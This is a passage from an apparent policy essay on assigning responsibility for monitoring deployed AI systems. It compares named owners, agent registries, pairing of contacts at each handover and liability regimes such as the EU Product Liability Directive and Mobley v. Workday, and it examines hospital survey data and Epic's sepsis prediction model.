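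But this plan names three people. If the assistant saves doctors an hour a day but omits allergies, the chief medical officer may want to keep it while the deputy director wants it off. The hospital needs either a rule that the safety limit prevails or one owner of the whole plan who can decide. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is difficult in complex organizations where people have conflicting priorities and definitions of success. They also warn that the cost of monitoring is a problem for health systems with limited resources.

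### Registries that turn away agents without an owner

Organizations have little reason to appoint an owner if nobody checks. Other organizations can press them to do so by refusing to deal with an AI agent unless they can find out who is behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. It argues that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. Under the proposal, organizations would admit only registered agents, and there would be a way to revoke an agent's authority.

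Suppose the hospital's assistant becomes an agent that also sends prescriptions to pharmacies. A pharmacy's computer would look the agent up before accepting a prescription, and would reject it if the agent had no registered owner or if someone had revoked the agent's authority. The hospital would then have a practical reason to keep the entry up to date.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that binds an agent's actions to a responsible human. The human gives the agent authority for a limited time and a limited set of actions, with a cryptographic signature that others can verify. If the human leaves and nobody renews the authority, it expires, so a forgotten agent would lose its access. The design also checks whether an agent behaves like the model its owner registered, to detect a secret swap. A similar check might alert a hospital to an unannounced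 model update, though it could easily miss one that changes only a few summaries in a thousand.

People can use a registry to find out whom to call, but it can't make that person pay attention. A registry like the one Blycha and colleagues propose may not name any individual, because the legal person it lists can be a company. A company could also register one employee as the owner of 5,000 agents. Blycha and colleagues list how to govern the registry and how to test their design empirically among the open questions.

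### Five tests of a named owner

These arrangements differ in what they give the owner besides a title, and Thompson's criteria can be used to judge them. An owner with no access to evidence can fairly plead ignorance, and one with no authority or resources can fairly claim to have had no real choice. Sharing an AI model between organizations creates two further requirements, because a deployment can outlast any one owner and the causes of its problems may lie in another company.

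The accountable person needs to see sampled summaries, complaints, logs and notices of new versions. A monthly report from the vendor is not enough, because the vendor chooses what goes into it. The accountable person also needs enough training to understand this evidence, or an adviser who understands it.

The owner must be able to suspend the assistant without permission from the people who benefit from it. Suppose the hospital discharges 50 patients a day and a new version omits an allergy from 2% of their summaries. The hospital then sends out one dangerous summary a day. If the owner has to wait for a committee that meets monthly, the hospital could send out 30 before the committee decides.

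**Resources.** A hospital needs to check about 900 summaries a month to spot a doubling of omissions, which takes 60 hours at four minutes each. An owner who gets half a day a week for the job, or about 16 hours a month, can check only 240. Thompson describes a similar problem in US intelligence. After the September 11 attacks, an official commission proposed a National Intelligence Director to coordinate the country's intelligence work, but the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

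Thompson observes that by the time anyone investigates a faulty organization, some of the people who designed it have left. The duty should therefore belong to a post, with a named holder, a deputy and a file that a successor can use. The file for the assistant would include past faults, test cases, contracts and the names of people to call. If the post falls vacant, someone more senior should take over the duty automatically. A merger or bankruptcy at the software firm also calls for a fresh check, since the hospital may suddenly lose its contacts there.

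The person accountable for a deployment must be able to get answers and action from the other companies involved. Thompson reports that when the Gulf rig exploded in 2010, the workers did not know who was in charge, and that employees of several companies had been making decisions about the well. The accountable person at a hospital can switch off the assistant, but only the contracts can require the software firm to hand over its logs or the AI company to explain an update.

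The table applies the tests to the arrangements described above.

| Arrangement | Test it passes most easily | Test it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner in a bank | Evidence, because the owner works closely with the model | Authority, if only the model risk function can restrict the model |
| Senior manager in a bank | Authority and resources | Evidence, because reports pass through several layers of staff |
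| Risk owner under the EU code | Resources, which the company commits to provide | Reach, because the developer sees little of what customers do |
| Person who acts under a Stanford plan | Authority, because the plan states the action in advance | Reach, because the plan binds only the hospital |
| Registered owner of an agent | Succession, if authority expires unless someone renews it | Evidence, because registration gives no view of what the agent does |

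The hardest test for an owner who works for a deployer is whether their authority extends to the other organizations involved. According to CMS, the Mills Review asked whether the Senior Managers Regime and similar rules in British finance suit chains of accountability between firms and model developers. TheCityUK, an industry body, wants clearer rules for cases involving complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers.

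Regulators can oversee some suppliers that a bank's senior manager has no authority over. The UK's Critical Third Parties Regime covers outside companies that the financial system depends on, but by January 2026 the government had not brought any major AI or cloud provider under it. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to do so by the end of the year. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Treasury said in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Mills Review calls for the FCA to ask for stronger powers of this kind in the longer term.

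### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to named owners is that they may be blamed for things they could barely influence. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

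Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but public accounts concentrated on them and paid less attention to the design of the systems that had left the operators and pilots poorly prepared.

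A person can be partly at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticized Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

The doctors who sign the hospital's summaries are already in a similar position, because each has a few minutes to notice something missing from the page. Naming an owner could create another such position higher up. The hospital could give the title to a junior manager with no budget, no access to logs and no power to switch off the assistant, then dismiss that person after the first death. This would satisfy a rule requiring a named owner for every deployment without making patients any safer. Capable people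 would also learn to refuse the post.

Supporters of named owners can answer that this objection applies to owners who fail the five tests. PA Consulting argues that an owner's mandate matters more than their title. It accepts that no senior manager can inspect every decision an AI agent makes, but treats this as a problem to solve when designing the controls. A rule could require an organization to show that the proposed owner passes all five tests before using the system. If nobody in the hospital has the necessary authority and evidence, the hospital isn't ready to use the assistant.

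The owner's duty can also be limited to taking reasonable steps, rather than preventing every harm. Regulators judge managers this way under the Senior Managers Regime, and a similar standard would protect an owner who checked the samples and acted on the results. Giving the owner a right to record refusals would also make them much harder to use as a scapegoat. If the deputy medical director asks for 60 hours of staff time a month and the finance director offers 16, a written record of the decision makes the finance director answerable for the gap. The same applies if the software firm refuses to release its logs.

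Neither answer fully addresses the limits on an owner's reach. The named owner at a hospital can pass the other four tests and still have no way to know that the AI company will release a new version tonight. If a patient is harmed the next morning, everyone can identify the owner but not the people who decided to release the new version.

### Pairing owners at each handover

To help an owner work across organizations, each organization could name a contact for the ones next to it in the chain. Each of the three handovers between the AI company and the hospital would then have a named person on each side who knows how to contact the other.

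The two people need different tasks, or each may wait for the other to act. For a version change, the upstream owner would have to send notice and get a reply, and the downstream owner would have to test the new version and confirm the result before it goes into use. If no reply came within two days, the upstream owner would have to call someone more senior. A notice sent to a general mailbox can sit unread for weeks, but under this rule the sender would find out.

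The pair also needs a rule for disagreements, as Thompson's parallel overseers do. Either owner could suspend the new version for the deployment they share, but both would have to agree to restart it. This favors safety but causes more interruptions. If four owners along the chain can each stop the assistant, and each does so by mistake once in 50 months, the hospital will lose it unnecessarily about once a year. That is tolerable for discharge summaries if doctors can write them by hand, but less so for a system that a ward can't work without.

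Pairing makes succession harder, because any one departure can leave a handover without a contact. Suppose each of the four organizations uses one person for all its handovers, and each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all four stay is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so in most years at least one contact will change. Each organization would have to tell its neighbors when its contact changes, and a test call every few months would reveal outdated names.

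Even with every pair in place, no single person would be responsible for the whole chain. Braham and van Hees's result suggests this is unavoidable, since nobody in the chain can force every outcome. The hospital's owner could still take the lead in an emergency and call the others together, because the hospital is closest to the patients. Unlike in an ordinary supply chain, a named person would hold each part of the responsibility.

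Naming an accountable person for each deployment would be costly for large developers because they have so many direct customers. One person could be the contact for dozens of customers with similar uses, but the developer would still have to pay for the staff. A large hospital group could require a named contact in its contract with the software firm, while a small clinic would have to accept whatever the firm offers. A frontier developer has even less reason to agree, unless the law requires it or the developer expects to pay for the harm.

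## Relying on liability for harm instead of an assigned owner

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to monitor its model even if no law or contract requires it to. Some people conclude that nobody needs to assign the monitoring. They argue that if the law makes the right companies pay when a model injures someone, those companies will decide among themselves who should monitor it, because preventing injuries will save them money.

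This view has influential supporters in the United States. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wants product liability rather than government approvals to discipline AI companies. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

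### Nissenbaum's case for strict liability

Nissenbaum proposed strict liability in a 1996 essay as a response to the problem of many hands. Someone who sues over an injury normally has to show who did something wrong, which can be impossible with software because so many people contributed to it. Under strict liability, the producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product even if nobody was careless, so the court doesn't have to identify who was at fault. The producer also can't avoid liability by calling the defect an unavoidable bug. Nissenbaum thought the producer should bear the cost and have the incentive to take more care, because it knows the software better than its customers do and profits from selling it.

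Nissenbaum did not offer liability as a substitute for holding people to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise warns that focusing only on who must pay compensation leaves out much of what matters about responsibility. A software firm could settle with a dead patient's family without ever explaining why the allergy was missing. Relying on liability instead of an assigned owner therefore goes further than Nissenbaum did.

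### What the liability rules mean

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By one common test, it failed if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a lack of care, but still has to show a defect that caused the injury.

Strict liability and negligence can both apply to one system. When a supplier modifies software for a client, strict liability could cover the original program and negligence could cover the modifications, according to Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*.

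If several companies are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. If liability is divided, each company owes only its own share, and the victim has to collect from all of them to recover the full amount. An indemnity can shift the cost from one company to another.

### When a firm will pay for monitoring

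Suppose there is a 20% chance this year that missing allergies will cause $1,000,000 of harm. The AI company, the cloud company, the software firm and the hospital would all be liable. Any one of them could halve the risk to 10% by spending $50,000 on monitoring. The expected harm would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so the monitoring is worth twice what it costs.

But each firm compares the cost with its own savings. Let P be the amount a firm expects to pay if the harm happens. Monitoring lowers the chance of harm by 0.1, so the firm will pay for it alone only if

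0.1 × P > $50,000, which means P > $500,000.

A firm must therefore expect to bear more than half of the harm.

| Liability rule | P for each solvent firm | Expected saving from monitoring | Does a firm monitor alone? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided equally | $250,000 | $25,000 | No | $1,000,000 |
| Divided equally, one firm insolvent | $250,000 | $25,000 | No | $750,000 |
| Joint, and the firm that pays recovers equal shares from the others | $250,000 | $25,000 | No | $1,000,000 |
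| Joint with recovery, one firm insolvent | $333,333 | $33,333 | No | $1,000,000 |
| Joint, and victims always collect from the software firm, which recovers nothing | $1,000,000 for the software firm, nothing for the others | $100,000 for the software firm | The software firm does | $1,000,000 |

Dividing liability equally is worse than the volunteer's dilemma, in which a party would monitor if it knew that no one else would. Under equal division, a party would not monitor even then, because it would spend $50,000 to save $25,000.

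Joint liability protects victims when one firm is insolvent, but it leads to monitoring only if one firm expects to pay most of the damages. If victims choose a firm at random and that firm can't recover anything from the others, each firm has a one in four chance of paying $1,000,000, which again averages $250,000.

A negligence rule gives each firm a stronger incentive to monitor, because a firm that monitors owes nothing. If a court would otherwise find all four firms careless and divide the damages equally, a firm that monitors avoids a 20% chance of paying $250,000. This saves it an expected $50,000, which only equals the cost of monitoring.

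Supporters of the liability view reply that the firms can make a deal. They could split the cost of monitoring, so that each pays $12,500 and saves $25,000. Or the software firm could indemnify the other three in return for $40,000 from each. It would then bear the whole harm, so it would become the owner of the monitoring without the government assigning it. Its expected cost would be $100,000 for the remaining risk plus $50,000 for monitoring, less the $120,000 it received, or $30,000. All four firms would be better off than without a deal, when each would expect to lose $50,000.

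This is the best argument for the liability view, but it holds only if the firms know about one another and have a rough idea of the risk. A hospital that doesn't know which AI company is involved can't bargain with it. The firm that accepts the risk must also be able to pay.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, comes close to Nissenbaum's remedy. It imposes strict liability for defective products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Software counts as a product, and the preamble adds that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Information does not count as a product, so the software firm might argue that a faulty summary is only information. A patient could answer that the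 defective product is the software that produced the summary.

The software firm would be the manufacturer of the hospital's assistant. The AI company could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless the fault came from the software firm's design or instructions. A hospital can be a manufacturer if it builds its own assistant. If it only uses the assistant, it is not a manufacturer, though it may still be liable under medical law.

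The rules on updates matter most for monitoring. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, and it also controls another company's updates if it authorized or consented to them. The software firm therefore probably couldn't defend itself by showing that the assistant listed every allergy on the day it was sold.

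The manufacturer has a defense if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while it controlled the product. The test is objective, so a firm that never looked for omissions can't rely on its ignorance.

Liability is joint and several, so a victim can recover full compensation from any liable company, and no contract can limit what that company owes the victim. But victims can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. Financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't qualify. If a bank refused a loan because an AI-written summary wrongly included a past bankruptcy, the applicant would have no claim under this directive.

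A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of those cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have helped victims of hiring discrimination, for example. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the center-right said that the AI Act was enough. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

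### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. In the hospital example, the law would cover the AI company, the software firm and the hospital. A narrower Connecticut rule, in force since October, stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

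AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the model itself, an excuse that Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet. It doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. The hospital, for example, can still blame the company that changed the model.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

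### Whether a vendor answers for its customers' decisions

The leading American case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes what happened next.

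In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's software put protected groups at a disadvantage. Federal employment law covers "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. A company that only sells spreadsheet software would not be an agent, even if an employer used the software to filter out older applicants.

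*Can AI Discriminate?* recounts that before the hearing, Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable under Workday's reading of the law if a vendor knew its tool excluded graduates of historically Black colleges but the employer didn't. Law and the Workplace (2024) describes her concern that employers could delegate discriminatory programs to outside software and leave its makers free of liability.

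According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an order of March 6, 2026 changed little. In the more important order of June 22, Judge Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed and rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove a case against each employer first.

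These orders decide only which claims can go ahead. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Chang proposes a test based on how much the software influences the decision. The vendor is an agent if recruiters could reject the software's recommendations but almost never do, but not if they treat its output as one consideration among several. A similar test would be whether doctors really review the discharge summaries they sign. But Chang's argument depends on the word "agent" in employment law, so it doesn't transfer directly to injured patients. It also excludes developers that publish a model's weights for employers to run themselves, because those employers have delegated nothing to the developers.

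### Harm that victims cannot trace

A patient who has an allergic reaction may never learn that an AI drafted the summary. Even if the patient finds out, it may be impossible to prove which company caused the omission, according to a discussion of Cobbe and colleagues in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

The latest filings in *Mobley* show how a vendor can use this difficulty in its defense. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. It argued that there was no evidence its AI features had scored most of them, and that none had shown an injury traceable to Workday. It also said the features came from two companies, used different training data, and worked differently for each customer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also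 argued that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These are Workday's claims, and the court will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

Weak evidence also reduces the incentive to monitor. If the software firm alone is liable for the $1,000,000 but victims can prove their case only 30% of the time, P is $300,000. That is below the $500,000 threshold, so the firm won't monitor.

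Disclosure duties can raise the chance that a victim can prove their case. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make a company hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. If victims could prove their case 60% of the time, P would be $600,000 and the firm would monitor.

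A company can disclose only the records it has kept, though, so disclosure works better alongside legal duties to keep logs and monitor the system, such as those in the AI Act.

Another remedy is market share liability, which Jotwell lists among the older legal models that are still useful. Victims who can't identify the maker of a harmful product collect from all the makers in proportion to their sales. This compensates victims, but a developer with 20% of the market pays 20% of the damages no matter how carefully it monitors its own model. In the example, its P would be only $200,000.

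### Losses larger than a firm's assets

A firm can't pay more than it has. If the software firm is worth $300,000, its P is at most $300,000 even when it is the only liable company. Monitoring would save it at most $30,000, so it would rather take the risk. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A deployer can also go bankrupt, and a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost more than any developer is worth.

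Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. An insurer that covered the whole $1,000,000 would expect to pay out $200,000 a year without monitoring and $100,000 with it. It could therefore take up to $100,000 off the premium of a firm that monitors, which is more than the firm spends on monitoring. It could also ask for test results before renewing the policy, so it would do some of an overseer's work with its own money at stake.

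The discount works only if the insurer can tell good monitoring from bad. A firm that pays the same premium either way has less reason to monitor its model than an uninsured one. Insurers set premiums using past claims, and a new model has none. They also rely on claims being mostly unrelated, but one faulty update could harm patients at hundreds of hospitals in the same week.

The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up schemes that compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent. These schemes would help victims, but a firm that expects a public scheme to pay has no added reason to monitor the model.

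### Contracts that push risk onto the weaker party

The bargain in which the software firm accepts the risk for $40,000 from each of the others assumes that the firm is free to refuse. A large AI company could instead demand an unpaid indemnity as a condition of access to its model. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers try to arrange supply chains so that they keep control while reducing their own legal risk. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

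Chang is more optimistic about contracts. Vendors and employers always divide the legal risk, and Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. Chang thinks the law should hold whoever actually makes the decision liable and let the companies reallocate the cost by contract. That works between a large vendor and a large employer, but less well for a small clinic with no bargaining power.

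Rules that protect victims can preserve a company's incentive to monitor even when a contract shifts liability to another firm. Suppose the software firm, worth $300,000, has indemnified the AI company. If patients can sue only the software firm, neither company's P reaches $500,000, so neither monitors. If the AI company is jointly liable and patients collect from it, it pays $1,000,000 and recovers at most $300,000 under the indemnity, so it loses at least $700,000. It will then monitor, or at least pay the software firm to do so. The EU directive's rule that companies can't use contracts to escape what they owe victims matters for this reason.

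Strong liability could also change the supply chain. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that strong liability could discourage open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. An AI company that sold its own discharge-summary product directly to hospitals would have fewer handovers at which a warning could get lost. But hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and small software firms might disappear.

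### Payment that arrives after the injury

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A liability rule guarantees at most compensation. It doesn't ensure that anyone will switch off the assistant tonight or correct the summaries family doctors already have.

Supporters reply that the threat of paying later makes companies careful now. This is how the numerical example works, but any payment can be years away. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group will be more than four years later. The manager who saves $50,000 by cancelling the monitoring this year may have left long before a court orders anyone to pay. Companies can also underestimate a risk that has not yet produced a lawsuit.

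Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a harmful practice before more people suffer, but someone has to notice the harm and bring the case. Even a company that takes the threat of a lawsuit seriously has to choose an employee to read the test results and decide when to switch the system off.

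## What happens to production models that nobody maintains

The proposals for assigning responsibility all assume that organizations neglect deployed models because each leaves the work to another. But organizations may monitor their models well enough despite confusion over who is responsible, or neglect them for some other reason, such as a lack of money. Hospitals offer the best evidence on both points. US hospitals answer a national survey about AI every year, and outside researchers have spent years testing one widely used hospital model. Most of this evidence concerns predictive models, which produce a risk score, rather than language models like the one that drafts discharge summaries.

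### How many hospitals monitor their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US general hospitals outside the federal system used predictive AI within their electronic health records. The analysis was done for the federal health technology office, which funds the survey behind it. The American Hospital Association sends that survey each year to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT to answer. Between April and September 2024, 51% of general hospitals outside the federal system replied, and the analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences between those that replied and those that didn't. The table shows how many of the hospitals using predictive AI checked their models on their own data.

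| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

About 79% of hospitals monitored at least some of their models after launch, 18% didn't know whether they did, and about 3% said they monitored none. The 18% is worrying because the person answering for each hospital is supposed to know the most about its technology.

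The 79% could also overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. A hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could count it the same way as one that samples its output every week. The survey doesn't cover what hospitals did with the results, and nobody verified the answers. On the other hand, some hospitals may have sensibly decided not to spend time checking a model that predicts missed appointments.

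In the survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and 38% named four or five. Only 23% named a single body. The most common answers were a committee for predictive AI (66%) and department heads (60%). The question covered only people inside the hospital or its parent health system, so the answers don't show how hospitals share the work with vendors, even though 80% of these hospitals used models from the company that supplies their record system.

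Having several accountable bodies may also help. Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to the three lines of defense in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. Hospitals with more committees should monitor less if those committees behave like the parties in the volunteer's dilemma, but should catch more problems if they behave like independent checkers. The survey recorded the number of accountable bodies and the amount of monitoring, but the published analysis doesn't compare the two. Another researcher could do so with the data, which the association sells.

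Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used a newer edition of the survey, with answers from 2025, and found that 77% of hospitals had adopted generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. About a third (34%) used AI to write discharge summaries, and two-thirds of those relied solely on their record-system company for it. The study covers who uses AI and who built it, but not who monitors it, so the latest national figures on monitoring date from before most hospitals had adopted generative AI.

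### What device makers plan and what researchers have observed

Companies that make medical AI may not be doing the monitoring that hospitals leave undone. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and lists weak surveillance after approval among four main gaps in US regulation.

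The 9% figure counts plans, so it is a poor measure of how much monitoring companies do. A manufacturer might monitor a device closely without a registered plan, or write a plan and ignore it. Combining the figure with the hospital survey would also give an unreliable estimate of how many tools nobody monitors, because the survey includes models that hospitals built themselves and models for billing and scheduling, many of which the FDA never reviewed.

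Few studies have directly observed what happens to unmaintained models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), searched four research databases up to February 2026 and screened 628 papers, of which only 18 met its criteria. Few of the 18 followed a model in live use, and many came from radiology. The review found little evidence on how hospitals adapt or retire models in routine practice. It excluded vendors' documents and regulators' databases, so it may have missed monitoring that was not reported in journals. Abandoned models are especially hard to study because nobody is monitoring them and writing reports that researchers could collect.

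### How Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems makes the record software that more than half of US hospitals use, and in 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis. The model is a fairly simple formula that combines vital signs, laboratory results and other items from the patient's record into a risk score, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. MedCity News (2021) explains that each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more patients but produces more alerts.

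| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Build the model and choose the data for training it | Epic |
| Sell it as part of the record system | Epic |
| Supply figures on its accuracy | Epic, on a website for customers |
| Choose the threshold and decide who receives alerts | Each hospital |
| Respond to alerts | Doctors and nurses |
| Test the model independently | Nobody in particular |

Epic was the developer, vendor and integrator, and the hospitals were the deployers. The chain had only two organizations, far fewer than for a typical product built on a frontier model.

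By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the company's sepsis prediction model. The researchers who later tested it blamed its rapid spread on easy installation and loose federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The medical news site STAT found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for using its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades, as summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The Becker's article includes a defense of the model that cites a 7% fall in sepsis deaths at Yale.

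The model's main weakness came from its training data. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to recognize patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and warnings about these patients are accurate but come too late to help.

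### What the first independent test found

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. The nurses noticed this problem before any researcher published one. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible explanations. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been correct but more than an overstretched staff could handle. The hospital acted within weeks because excessive alerts interrupt people. Nurses had no similar way to notice patients the model missed, because those patients triggered no alert.

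Researchers at the university looked for those cases. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

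At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alerted stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. All but 183 of those patients were already receiving timely antibiotics, so the alert might have helped a patient with sepsis in about one alerted stay in 38.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's argument that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wanted to flag more potential cases, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. Epic's point about the number of alerts is fair, but the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.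 A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Epic added that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures.

Part of the dispute was over the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to patients or hospitals. In outside tests of the model, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a study by MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, that had favorable results for sepsis warnings. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from Michigan's or MetroHealth's results how well the model worked on its own patients.

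The case looks like a good example of each party relying on another, since a hospital could trust Epic's accuracy figures and Epic could trust each hospital to tune the model. An editorial published with the Michigan study recommended that health systems employ data scientists who could test such models, but predicted that more of the responsibility would fall on developers as models became too complex for hospitals to check. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists the model as one of four examples of an "accountability vacuum", a gap in how organizations assign responsibilities and carry them out.

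Shared responsibility can explain only part of what went wrong. Epic chose the faulty definition of sepsis by itself, before any hospital had installed the model, so the model was weak from the start rather than a good one that decayed. The division of work probably let the fault go unreported for three years. Michigan's researchers needed only their own hospital's records and the skill to analyze them. Other large teaching hospitals could have done the same study, but none of them was responsible for doing it.

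### The replacement, and the hospitals that kept the old version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). By that account, the work began four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it, though earlier complaints may have.

The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis. The first version applied the same fixed weights at every hospital. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. This should make the model fit local patients better, but it gives the hospital more work.

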